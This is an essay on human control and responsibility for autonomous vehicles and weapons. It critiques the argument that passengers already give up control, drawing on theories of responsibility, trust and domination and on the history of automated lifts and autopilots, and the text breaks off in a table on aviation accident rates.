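# Human control and moral responsibility in autonomous vehicles and weapons

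## The argument that passengers have already given up control

Autonomous vehicles and weapons do things that people used to do, without moment-by-moment human direction. A robotaxi carries passengers with no human driver on board. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Both raise the questions of how much control people should keep and who should be held responsible when a machine injures or kills someone. Philosophers and lawyers worry in particular about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for blame.

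One reply to these worries is that people gave up control long ago and hardly noticed. Simon Watson, a lecturer in robotic systems at the University of Manchester, made this argument in *Killer robots, free will and the illusion of control*, an essay published on The Conversation on 2 January 2018.

Watson begins by saying that people who do not control something themselves take comfort in thinking that someone else does. They trust that this other person, who has free will and empathy, will make the right choice if something goes wrong. But he argues that humans are unpredictable, because each of the 7.6 billion people then alive had their own moral code, experiences and psychological make-up, all of which affect how a person reacts under stress.

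Watson illustrates this with a version of the trolley problem. A child runs out in front of a car, too close for the driver to stop. Swerving left would hit pedestrians, and swerving right would hit oncoming traffic and kill both drivers. A human driver would brake and subconsciously settle on one of the three outcomes, without ever fully knowing why, and everyone would agree that the position was impossible. With an autonomous car, engineers could trace the decision and the sensor readings behind it, and could simulate the scene thousands of times beforehand. Humans would have programmed the outcome, but Watson expects it to reflect a consensus "across the scientific, political and social spectrum" rather than one person's choice. He adds that accidents fell when automation replaced human control of lifts and aircraft, and he expects the same on the roads.

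Much of his discussion of weapons is about feasibility. He says anyone could make a crude killing robot from a toy drone, a camera and some code from the internet, or simply drop a rock on someone from a quadcopter. Facial recognition and satellite navigation are already in laptops and phones, so nobody can realistically stop research on them. He adds that nobody called for a ban on cars after terrorists used them as weapons, because the benefits of cars far outweigh the risks. He thinks robots that decide for themselves whom to kill are a very long way off.

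The argument that people give up control whenever they get into a taxi, a plane or a bus appears only in the closing lines. If another human appears to be in control, passengers "seem happy to give them the benefit of the doubt". The conclusion is that, since machines are more reliable and more accountable than humans, society should see through the illusion and let machines operate.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

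1. People who board a taxi, a plane or a bus give up control.
2. They accept this because another human appears to be in charge, and they presume that this human will act well.
3. Humans are unpredictable.
4. Machines are much more reliable than humans.
5. Machines are more accountable than humans.
6. Therefore society should relinquish control and let machines do what their designers built them to do, weapons included.

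The first four steps are factual claims that evidence could support or undermine. Step 2 is a claim about psychology, for which Watson cites no study. Step 5 is part factual and part moral, because "accountable" can mean either that investigators can reconstruct what happened or that somebody has to answer for it. Step 6 is moral, and it follows from the others only if we add a premise that Watson leaves unstated, that control ought to go to whoever, or whatever, exercises it most reliably and leaves the best record. Most people would probably accept that premise for a lift, but some critics of autonomous weapons reject it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports these critics' view that it is wrong in principle for a machine to control a human being's life and death, however advanced the machine.

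The words "weapons included" are an interpretation, though a fair one. Watson never writes that armies should hand targeting over to software, but his last sentence makes no exception for weapons, and his essay has killer robots in its title. He gives no reason why the safety record of lifts and airliners should carry over to weapons. His section on weapons argues that nobody can prevent the technology, not that people should stop trying to control it. His view that self-directed killing machines are remote was also disputable at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote a few weeks later that Britain, Israel and Norway were already deploying autonomous weapons. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since a weapon can select a target, such as a ship or a radar, without picking out a person to kill.

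The general argument is older than Watson. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997), Richard Hamming, a mathematician who taught engineering to military officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, recalls that class discussions of computers often began with someone saying he did not want his life to depend on a machine. Hamming would ask whether the speaker opposed pacemakers. He also pointed out that modern pilots cannot control their aircraft without machines to stabilise them, and that in emergency wards a computer monitors the patients and calls the nurse. When students said they did not want machines to control their lives, he mentioned traffic lights.

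Hamming's examples are better than Watson's in one respect, because they show people already depending on machines, while Watson's passengers depend on other people. His conclusion is also more modest. He cared about what humans and machines could do together, and he predicted that a human doctor would stand between the patient and the machine for a long time.

### What a passenger gives up

Whether step 1 is true depends on what "control" means. It can mean choosing the goal, steering, being able to stop, or answering for the result. A taxi passenger names the destination and can usually ask the driver to pull over, but does not steer. A bus passenger chooses among routes someone else planned. An airline passenger can neither steer nor get off during the flight. Passengers mostly lack operational control, which means steering a process moment by moment or being able to step in and change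 it while it runs, but they still choose where to go. The advice to "relinquish control" over weapons is ambiguous in the same way, since a commander who sets the goal and can still call the weapon back has relinquished much less than one who cannot call it back.

A distinction from the philosophy of free will, developed by John Martin Fischer, partly with Mark Ravizza, bears on who deserves blame. Suppose a driver wants to turn right, signals, and turns the wheel, but could have gone left instead. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), Fischer calls the driver's actual guiding of the car "guidance control" and the power to guide it somewhere else "regulative control".

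Guidance control and regulative control usually go together. To separate them, Fischer imagines a driving-school car with dual controls. The learner turns right for reasons of his own. The instructor does nothing, but would have steered the car right if the learner had shown any inclination to go another way. The learner therefore has guidance control, because he steers the car, but not regulative control, because the car could not have gone anywhere else. In the main version of the example, a hidden fault in the steering takes the place of the instructor. Fischer thinks moral responsibility requires only guidance control, so a learner who turned right in order to hit someone could not excuse himself on the grounds that the instructor would have made the car turn right anyway.

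Guidance control is more than causing something to happen. A driver who jerks the wheel in a sneeze or a seizure causes the car to turn but does not guide it, as Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, points out. Two conditions have to hold:

- The process that leads to the act must respond to reasons. To test this, one holds fixed the way in which the person actually decides and asks what would happen if there were good reason to act differently. Fischer does not require that the person would always do the right thing, which would excuse every weak-willed or wicked agent. He requires a coherent pattern of recognising reasons, moral ones among them, and that the person would act on at least some of them.
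- The process must be the agent's own. This rules out hypnosis, brainwashing and secret manipulation of the brain.

A person guides an event in the outside world only if the event also depends on what he does with his body. If turning the wheel makes no difference to the car, the driver does not guide it.

Some philosophers reject the lesson of the dual-control car. They say that the learner could at least have *tried* to turn left, and that his responsibility rests on this remaining option. Fischer answers with cases in the style of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, where an intervener stands ready to act on the person's brain at the first inclination to choose otherwise. Fischer argues that any alternative left in such a case is too slight to be what makes anyone responsible. The dispute continues, but his theory appeals to people who write about machines because it bases responsibility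 on features of the decision process and does not require freedom from all causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on it for that reason, without taking sides in the wider debate.

The instructor's position resembles that of anyone who supervises a machine. Fischer discusses a man, John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and cannot be bothered to help. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer concludes that John is responsible for not trying but not for failing to save the child. By the same reasoning, an instructor whose brake could not have stopped the car in time may be responsible for his inattention but not for the collision.

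The passenger in the back seat has neither kind of control over the car's movements, but the driver has guidance control, which step 1 leaves out. In Watson's taxi and bus examples, control passes from the passenger to a driver who can recognise moral reasons and whom others can blame. So passengers may be content for a better reason than an illusion, and the argument would have to show whether that reason still holds when a machine replaces the driver.

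### Who answers: causal, moral and legal responsibility

A failed brake can be causally responsible for a crash, but it can't be morally responsible, because moral responsibility is about who deserves praise or blame. Fischer lists several accounts of moral responsibility: being a fitting target of attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, being open to moral judgement, or being someone whom others can legitimately ask for an explanation. Legal responsibility is different from both, and varies with the branch of law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that tort liability and strict liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company might therefore have to pay for an accident even if no individual is morally to blame.

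A person can also be morally responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver who hits someone may be unable to respond to reasons at the time, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Handing a decision to a device does not necessarily remove responsibility either. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put it, cannot blame the system for the result. On this view, a person can give up operational control and still be responsible for doing so.

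This matters for step 5. Watson calls machines more accountable because engineers can trace their decisions. That helps to establish causal responsibility, and it is an advantage over a driver who cannot say why he swerved. Hamming wrote that a detailed analysis of a program can prove that it made a mistake, in a way that is impossible with a human doctor. But he asked whom the patient would then sue: the machine, the programmer, the experts who supplied the rules, or the people who put the rules in order. He also noticed that sellers of software disclaimed all responsibility for it, while the law forgave a human doctor who had shown "due prudence". If anything, Watson's social consensus makes the difficulty worse, because as more people share in the car's choice, it becomes harder to find one who should answer for it.

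### What psychologists mean by an illusion of control

Watson's title uses the term "illusion of control" more broadly than the psychologist Ellen Langer, who introduced it in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). Langer defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that people would feel unduly confident in games of chance that had features of games of skill: choice, competition, familiarity and involvement.

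*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the two lottery experiments most relevant to control. In the better known one, Langer sold office workers one-dollar lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven people chose their own tickets. The experimenter picked tickets for another 26, matching each to one chosen by someone in the first group. Just before the draw, she asked everyone how much they would want to sell their ticket back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although choosing a ticket could not affect the draw.

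The other experiment varied how involved participants were with their lottery tickets. Some learned the three numbers on their ticket over successive days, and others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

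These results are harder to interpret than they once seemed. A person may want more money for a ticket because he likes the player on it, or because he dreads selling it and then seeing it win, and neither reason requires a belief in control. In 1995 Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber reported four attempts to replicate Langer's finding and a related one, and none succeeded, according to *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people who picked their own lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people who were given numbers rated it at 5.45. Where choosers did favour their own option, they had favoured it before they chose, so their choice reflected a mistaken belief rather than causing it.

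Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but they do not think this disproves the illusion of control. Real gamblers play family birthdays and avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, and people with gambling problems believe more strongly than others that they can influence chance. Some people do seem to overrate their influence over chance, but Langer's lottery experiment seems to be weaker evidence of how they come to do so than its fame suggests.

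Either way, Watson's passengers are not under this illusion. *The Deployment of Personal Luck* divides it into two errors: taking a chance event to be controllable, and believing that one can control it oneself. A taxi passenger makes neither error, because a taxi ride is not a chance event and she knows that she is not driving. She believes that the driver is in control, which is usually true. Her belief would be an illusion if the driver had much less control than she supposes, and her confidence would be misplaced if drivers were much worse at their job than she supposes. Both possibilities concern drivers, so experiments with lottery tickets cannot settle them.

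One form of the illusion of control would matter more for machines. *Responsibility and the illusion of control*, from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, starts with buttons at traffic lights that only give pedestrians a feeling of control. It then describes a hypothetical car that softens its owner's braking without telling her. She would feel safer, and also more responsible for what the car did. If the car then hit someone, people might blame her for how she had used a pedal that no longer did what she thought.

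## Taxis and buses with a human driver

Suppose a woman takes a taxi home one evening and a bus to work the next morning. On each ride, she makes some of the decisions, the driver makes others, and people who are not in the vehicle make the rest.

| Who decides | Taxi | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger | Whether to travel, which cab or firm to use, the destination, sometimes the route, when to ask the driver to stop | Whether to travel, which service to catch, at which stop to get off |
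| The driver | Speed, lane, distance from the car in front, when to brake, usually the route | Speed, lane, distance from the car in front, when to brake, when to pull away from a stop |
| Neither, during the ride | The condition of the brakes, the traffic rules, who may hold a licence, often the fare scale | All of these, and also the route, the timetable and the driver's shifts |

The driver makes nearly all the decisions that could kill someone in the next ten seconds, while the passenger decides what the trip is for. Whether the passenger has lost control by getting in depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she left her own car at home, she has given up steering she would have done herself, but if she cannot drive, she has given up no steering and can now get home. Scott Powell says much the same of planes and trains in *Are you willing to give up the steering wheel?*, a post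 for the engineering firm Aurecon, where he writes that passengers do not really relinquish control because they never had it.

A stronger reply to Watson is that choosing whom to rely on is a way of exercising control. The philosopher Karen Jones imagines a world in which everyone is moral, rational and transparent to everyone else, but nobody acts because someone is counting on them. People there could predict one another but could not enlist one another in their plans. A taxi passenger does enlist the driver, who turns left because the passenger wants to go left.

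This reply works better for the taxi than for the bus. A bus passenger does not choose her driver, and if it is the last bus of the night, her only alternative may be to walk. A taxi passenger has some choice of driver, but that choice gives her almost no control over how well the person drives once the journey starts. Most passengers also cannot tell a good driver from a bad one by looking through the window, so whoever issues the licences has already done most of the selecting for them.

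A passenger's lack of control over the driver is normal wherever people trust each other. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, published by the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, quotes the philosopher Annette Baier's remark that people can trust others only when they have limited knowledge of them and, usually, even less control over them. A passenger who could correct every turn of the wheel would not need to trust the driver.

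### Trusting a driver and relying on one

Philosophers usually distinguish trusting people from merely relying on them. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), explained the difference in terms of goodwill. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. People who trust someone count on that person's goodwill towards them, and can be harmed if it runs out. Baier's first attempt at a definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

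Baier applies this to strangers as well as friends. She says we put our bodily safety into the hands of pilots, drivers and doctors "with scarcely any sense of recklessness". In her analysis, trusting someone means letting them look after a particular thing, with some discretion over how they do it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even if she meant well. A taxi driver can use his discretion to go round a closed road, but he exceeds it if he takes his passenger home because he thinks she would be better off there than at the bar she asked for.

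Discretion also makes abuse easy to hide. Baier points out that surgeons and plumbers can pass off negligence or ill will as an honest judgement that turned out badly. Similarly, a taxi driver who takes the long way round can blame the traffic, and a visitor to the city may believe him. A bus driver on a fixed route has fewer opportunities to do this.

Failures of trust also differ in seriousness. Baier wrote that trusting people "can be betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later writers for ignoring the possibility of being "let down". A driver who carelessly misses a turning lets his passenger down, whereas one who robs her betrays her.

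Goodwill may be too much to expect of a bus driver, who may never see the passengers on the upper deck. Onora O'Neill argued against Baier that a patient can trust a doctor because of her professionalism, without expecting goodwill. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to meet it. This account fits the bus driver well, because his job commits him to carrying whoever boards.

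Richard Holton (1994) described trust as reliance from a "participant stance", in which a person is prepared to praise, blame and feel betrayed by someone else. Holton thinks people can sometimes decide to trust before they have the evidence, as in the drama exercise where one person falls backwards into the arms of the others. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a difficulty for both Baier and Holton: reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. For example, a passenger has an excellent reason to rely on the driver of the last bus of the night, even though its being the last bus is no reason to think well of him.

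In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that there is another form of trust, which people also have in objects. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. Someone who trusts a rope, for example, is disposed to accept straight away that it will hold, and has a further disposition to brush aside questions about it. Strong evidence can overcome these dispositions, but a passing worry does not.

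Nguyen's main example is learning to climb. Beginners may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and may already be hanging from one, yet they keep worrying about it. The climbing instructor Arno Ilgner has them jump repeatedly from a little above their last anchor point until they are bored, and then from slightly higher. Nguyen says they trust the rope once they stop thinking about it. He lost this kind of trust in other drivers when a car swerved across a narrow highway and hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought as well of the average driver's goodwill as before and relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop questioning what they would do.

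I think of a passenger reading her phone in the back of a cab.

The passenger is probably not assessing the driver's goodwill or commitments, so Nguyen's account describes her better than the others do. It also weakens step 2 of Watson's argument, that passengers accept the loss of control because a human appears to be in charge. If people also trust ropes and ladders without question, her calm may come from hundreds of uneventful journeys, which a machine could also provide. But her calm does not show that her trust is justified. Nguyen says that the unquestioning attitude saves effort by removing checks, and he calls people gullible if they adopt it too readily towards new technology.

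These theories differ on whether a passenger can trust a car with no driver. On Baier's view, she could rely on the car but not trust it, because it has no goodwill. She could still trust the company that runs it, since Baier allows that people can trust firms. Holton's view leads to the same answer, as long as it makes no sense to blame the car. Nguyen would say she can trust the car itself. Sanford Goldberg thinks that people who feel betrayed by a device are really holding its designers to account, but Nguyen replies that a climber wondering about an old rope wants to know what has happened to that particular rope, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's intentions.

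Jonathan Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees that people do trust ladders. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic kind of trust in people, objects and surroundings that comes before any ability to form justified beliefs about them. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks what we need the concept of trust for. Whether we call it trust probably matters less than what happens after a failure. A passenger can demand an explanation from a driver who lets her down, but if a machine fails her, she has to find the people responsible for it.

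### The driver's power over the passenger

Republican political philosophers, following a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, think that depending on someone else's goodwill is itself a kind of unfreedom. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) starts his account of domination with a single choice, a set of options that are up to the person choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern republicans roughly hold that one person dominates another if he has discretionary power to interfere with such choices, even if he never uses it. For example, a slaver who never interferes with the people he has enslaved still dominates them.

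A taxi passenger can choose to go home, go to a friend's house or get out. Once the car is moving, any driver, honest or not, has the physical power to take away any of these options, and being pleasant to him does not remove that power. *Freedom*, a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes Pettit's argument that if freedom were only the absence of interference, people could make themselves free by ingratiating themselves with anyone inclined to interfere. Pettit considers this absurd. A passenger who laughs at the driver's jokes because she is afraid of him is not free in Pettit's sense, even if he takes her straight home.

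For republicans, then, the question is whether the driver's power is arbitrary. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) compares three definitions, and a licensed taxi driver does better on some than on others:

- Frank Lovett calls power arbitrary if it is unconstrained. The driver's power is not, because criminal law, traffic law and the terms of his licence all limit what he may do.
- Pettit's recent work calls power arbitrary if the people subject to it do not control it. The passenger controls the destination and can ask to stop, but she has little say in how the driver drives, and she influences the licensing rules only as a voter.
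- Pettit's early work calls power arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of those subject to it. Fear of complaints, and of losing his licence, gives the driver a reason to look after her. A fare that rises with distance gives him a reason to take the long way round.

The right to get out is of limited help to passengers. They cannot get out at 70 miles an hour, and on an unlit road at midnight it may be safer to stay in. Even when they can get out safely, those without a car can leave one taxi only for another. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* similarly argues that capitalists dominate workers even when workers can easily leave a particular firm. The comparison is imperfect because councils or apps often set the terms on which taxi drivers work, and drivers have little power as a group over their passengers.

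Licensing can also fail, because it protects passengers only if someone acts on complaints. In 2009 an English court convicted John Worboys, a licensed London taxi driver, of drugging and sexually assaulting female passengers. His licence probably made passengers more willing to get into his cab. Women had reported attacks years before his conviction, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court held the police liable for serious failures in their investigations.

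In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) doubts that checks can ever do what Pettit wants, arguing that a people strong enough to resist their government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Taxis raise a similar problem on a small scale. An authority that can take a driver off the road has considerable power over him, and the passenger depends on the authority to use that power well. Even so, most people would rather depend on a public body with rules and appeals than on the mood of one driver.

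Domination requires someone who could choose to interfere, so faulty brakes can injure a passenger without dominating her. Removing the driver would therefore remove one person's power over her, but the company that controlled the car remotely could still have power over her. The Prindle Institute, introducing an interview with Nguyen, similarly says that unquestioning trust in phones and software puts people at the mercy of large corporations.

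### Voluntary risk and the feeling of control

Even a careful driver exposes passengers to a risk they cannot reduce by their own skill. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much risk of this kind society tolerates. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as car travel, flying and hunting, and compared them with the estimated monetary value of the benefits. He concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits.

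A taxi ride has features of both the voluntary and the involuntary risks that Starr distinguishes, because the passenger chooses to take it but someone else determines how dangerous it is. If people tolerate the risk because they chose it, their tolerance is little evidence that they would accept risks they never agreed to.

The figure of 1,000 also depends heavily on assumptions, as Otway and Cohen found when they reanalysed Starr's data in 1975. A deeper problem with Starr's method is that people may put up with a risk they find unacceptable because they know too little about it or have no alternative. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly about acceptable risk in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, judged 30 activities and technologies. They wanted stricter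 standards for involuntary risks, but also for risks that were unfamiliar or hard to control. Since these features often occur together, it is difficult to tell how much of Starr's gap is due to voluntariness.

Other experiments compare drivers with passengers directly. In *It Won't Happen to Me* (1993), the psychologist Frank McKenna reported that people thought themselves less likely than average to have an accident when they were driving, but not when they were passengers. In *The Effect of Perceived Control on Risk Taking* (1999), Mark Horswill and McKenna showed participants filmed road scenes and asked some to respond as if they were driving and others as if they were passengers. Those who imagined themselves driving accepted more risk.

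These findings count against the idea that another human's presence makes passengers complacent. People seem to trust their own driving more than that of the person driving them. Some of the passengers' caution may be sensible, since a passenger cannot brake when she notices a hazard. However, both studies compare driving oneself with being driven by another human, so they cannot show whether people would be more at ease with a human driver than with a machine. The 1999 experiment also measured what people chose while watching a film, which may differ from what they would accept in a real taxi.

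### What a passenger can reasonably presume

People who hail a cab usually know nothing about that particular driver, but they know quite a lot about drivers in general, which gives them an empirical reason to trust him. *Why We're not Ready for AI to Take the Wheel…Yet*, on the blog Out of My Gord, claims that they know nothing about the driver and have no such reason. In the United States in 2023, 1.26 people died on the roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. At that rate, a five-mile ride would involve a death about once in 16 million rides. The death rate is only a rough guide to taxis, because it covers every kind of driver, including drunk ones, and counts pedestrians among the dead.

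The benefit of the doubt combines a presumption of good faith with a presumption of competence, and the two need different support. Baier's standard for presuming good faith is fairly low. Reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. *Baier's Hume* quotes her view that people start out trusting, and that we need to explain why they stop. A passenger who sees nothing wrong can therefore presume that her driver means her no harm.

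The fact that the driver is human gives this presumption some support. He is in the same vehicle, so a crash would probably hurt him too, and Baier thinks the best reason to be confident that someone will take care of something is that it is a good for both parties. He can also understand a passenger who says she feels ill, and he has the guidance control that makes it fair to blame him. None of this makes him competent, and a tired driver may cause a crash even though he shares the risk.

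Passengers' trust in a driver's competence depends much more on institutions. Few people would board a bus driven by an unlicensed stranger, even though he is as human as the usual driver. Hardly anyone minds when one qualified driver takes over from another mid-route. Passengers are relying on the driving test, the medical rules, the limits on working hours, the inspection of the brakes, and an employer who can dismiss a bad driver. In England a council must also satisfy itself that a taxi driver is a "fit and proper person" before licensing him. Where these arrangements are weak or corrupt, passengers have less reason to presume that even a friendly driver is competent.

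Watson could accept most of this and reply that machines can pass tests too. They can, but the presumption then applies only to machines that have passed a suitable test and have an inspector to check them and someone to answer for them. The presumption in favour of a human driver is just as conditional. It covers little more than driving the agreed route, and it should weaken if he looks at his phone, drifts out of his lane or takes an unexplained turning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether someone can monitor another person beyond a certain point and still trust them. A passenger who follows the route on a map may trust her driver a little less in Nguyen's sense, but she will notice sooner if he goes the wrong way.

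## Lifts and airliners: when machines took over from operators

In the essay that the University of Manchester republished, Watson gives lifts in the early twentieth century and aircraft in the late twentieth as examples of automation reducing accidents. Both became far safer, but airline pilots kept their jobs and lift operators did not, so only the lift could show what happens when a machine replaces the human altogether.

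### How lifts lost their operators

The operator of an early passenger lift opened and closed the doors and brought the car level with each floor by hand, sometimes misjudging the position. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a radio report for NPR (Henn, 2015), the lift historian Lee Gray described businessmen leaping into a car as it left. A man who tripped might land half in and half out, and the operator would have no time to stop the car.

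Engineers automated the lift operator's work one task at a time. According to Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, in Elevator World, the operator at first controlled starting, stopping, direction and acceleration. Automatic devices then controlled the acceleration, levelled the car exactly at each floor and set when it began to slow down. In 1925 engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for patents on systems that automated more of the work. In one version an operator still pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car. Another had no operator and gave passengers a panel with floor buttons, a switch for changing direction and a safety switch for stopping the car.

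Simple push-button lifts were running in private houses by 1900, so Watson is right that the technology dates from the early twentieth century, but most lifts kept their operators much longer. Henn reports that a 1945 strike by New York's operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and that building owners demanded a change. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that a new electronic system made push-button lifts practical in busy offices for the first time. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) quotes the president of the operators' union as saying that New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963.

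Owners had a strong financial motive to automate. The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. Sellers also promoted automatic lifts as safer. Gray, in the second part of *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, quotes a 1926 Otis advertisement that called push-button lifts "safer and surer than human hands and heads". Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* quotes a 1953 patent application in which the inventor Charles Lerch called automatic lifts "substantially safer" because they did not depend on fallible human judgement. Watson made the same argument 65 years after Lerch, but Otis and Lerch had lifts to sell, and neither quotation comes with accident figures.

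### What riders feared and what reassured them

Riders were slow to accept driverless lifts. Gray told Henn that people would walk into one, look round, walk straight out and ask where the operator was. This fits step 2 of Watson's argument quite well, since these riders wanted a human in charge even though operators made mistakes.

But some riders were afraid of other people, not the machinery. In 1963, some young women in New York refused to board an empty lift and waited until half a dozen others had got in. Pessimists Archive reproduces a 1953 newspaper item in which the leader of a Chicago operators' union argued that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings. He was defending his members' jobs, and New York had no police figures showing that crime had risen with automatic lifts. Still, an operator was also a witness and someone to ask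 for help, and making lifts stop more accurately at each floor did not replace either.

Manufacturers answered with advertising and new equipment. Early advertisements showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes a recorded voice that Westinghouse introduced in a New York office building in 1954. The voice asked passengers to press a floor button. If someone pressed the red emergency button, it explained why the car had stopped and how to restart it. After a mechanical failure, it directed passengers to an alarm bell that would bring the engineer. Owners also kept operators in lifts that no longer needed them, until tenants became, in The New Yorker's words, "brave enough to do their own button pushing".

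Henn credits the stop button, the telephone and the voice with winning riders over. Nobody seems to have tested their effects separately, and familiarity may have helped just as much. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, doubted that operatorless lifts would ever suit busy offices. He patented a system that moved the operators to a console on the ground floor, where they would watch each car by television, ask passengers for their floor and send the car there.

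When lifts became automatic, riders gained a little operational control and operators lost theirs. In an operated lift, a rider told the operator where she wanted to go. In an automatic one, she chooses the floor herself and can halt the car if there is a stop button. The lift is therefore a poor precedent for asking people to give up control, although it remains a good precedent for trusting a machine.

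### Whether automatic lifts were safer

The best documented improvement came while operators still ran the lifts. In *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, a study for the US Bureau of Standards, Oakes and Dickinson (1921) attributed 73.8% of the lift accidents that killed members of the public to the lack of an interlock. An interlock keeps the car from moving until the shaft door has closed and locked, and keeps the door locked when the car is elsewhere. Half of these deaths were falls down the shaft, and in the other half a moving car crushed someone against the floor or the door frame.

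Philadelphia law required interlocks on passenger lifts but exempted freight lifts. In 1918, lift accidents killed 23 people in the city. Only four died on passenger lifts, three of them operators or mechanics, and the other 19 died on freight lifts. The comparison is imperfect because many freight lifts were open platforms, which would have been more dangerous anyway.

The interlock overrides an operator who tries to leave with the door open, so Watson could fairly claim it as a kind of automation, but it left the operator in charge of everything else. It also worked only if people did not disable it. Oakes and Dickinson checked 504 landings with electromechanical interlocks in uptown New York and found 29% of them unprotected because someone had left the emergency switch on, although the equipment itself was sound. They also found a marked difference between places that enforced their lift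 laws and places that did not.

Most accidents of the period involved human error. Gray read more than 1,000 accident descriptions for Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019) and found very few mechanical failures. But many of the errors were not the operator's. In 1906 a man in Chicago's Reliance Building stepped through half-open doors on the seventh floor while the car was at the sixth. A working interlock would have saved him, but replacing the operator would not have.

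Lifts have become much safer since then. Oakes and Dickinson list 721 deaths in Manhattan from 1907 to 1918, or about 60 a year. In 2015, five people died in lift accidents in all of New York City, according to Claims Journal's *Elevator Safety Campaign Launched in New York City* (2016). *Deaths and injuries involving elevators or escalators (superseded)* (2006) reports about 30 deaths a year from lifts and escalators in the entire United States, almost half of them among people working on or near the equipment.

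No one knows how much of this improvement came from removing operators. Gray notes that the half-century after 1920 brought the first widespread legal requirement for interlocks, a national safety code and the operatorless lift, so their effects overlap. The early figures are also patchy. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* explains that no national agency collected them, and that Oakes and Dickinson relied partly on newspaper cuttings. Isolating the effect of automation would require comparing operated and automatic lifts with the same doors, inspections and traffic, and these records contain no such comparison.

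The fall in deaths counts against the fear that lifts would become dangerous without operators. But removing operators created at least one new hazard, because unsupervised passengers crowded into the cars. According to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, the 1955 edition of the American code therefore required passenger lifts to cope with a 25% overload. The NYC Administrative Code's *Section 27-1005* treats a person and a machine as alternatives, requiring a competent adult operator in powered lifts unless they are automatic.

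### What the autopilot does and what pilots still do

A lift can deal with most faults by stopping, which leaves its passengers stuck but usually safe. A train on London's Docklands Light Railway can do the same. The railway has run without drivers since 1987, and an essay on The Conversation cites it as proof that driverless transport works. An airliner cannot stop in the air, so if its automatic systems fail, someone or something still has to fly it to a runway.

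An autopilot holds the height, heading and speed that the pilots select. With a flight management computer, it can follow an entire route that the pilots have entered, while an automatic throttle adjusts the engines. Pilots still decide how much fuel to carry, steer on the ground, take off, talk to controllers, avoid storms, lower the flaps and wheels, and judge whether to continue an approach. They usually land by hand. In thick fog, an airliner can land itself if both it and the airport have the right equipment, but the pilots set up the landing and watch for faults.

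Flight-envelope protection operates even when a pilot is flying by hand. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. If the pilot pulls back too hard, the computers can hold the aircraft short of a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. On Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft in normal operation, the pilot cannot exceed the limits the computers set. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the controls resist, but the pilot can exceed the limits by using more force. Like the lift interlock, the protection limits what a human can do without replacing the human.

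### Fatal accidents by generation of aircraft

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built airliners, with a few others, into four generations according to their cockpit technology.

| Generation | In service from | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
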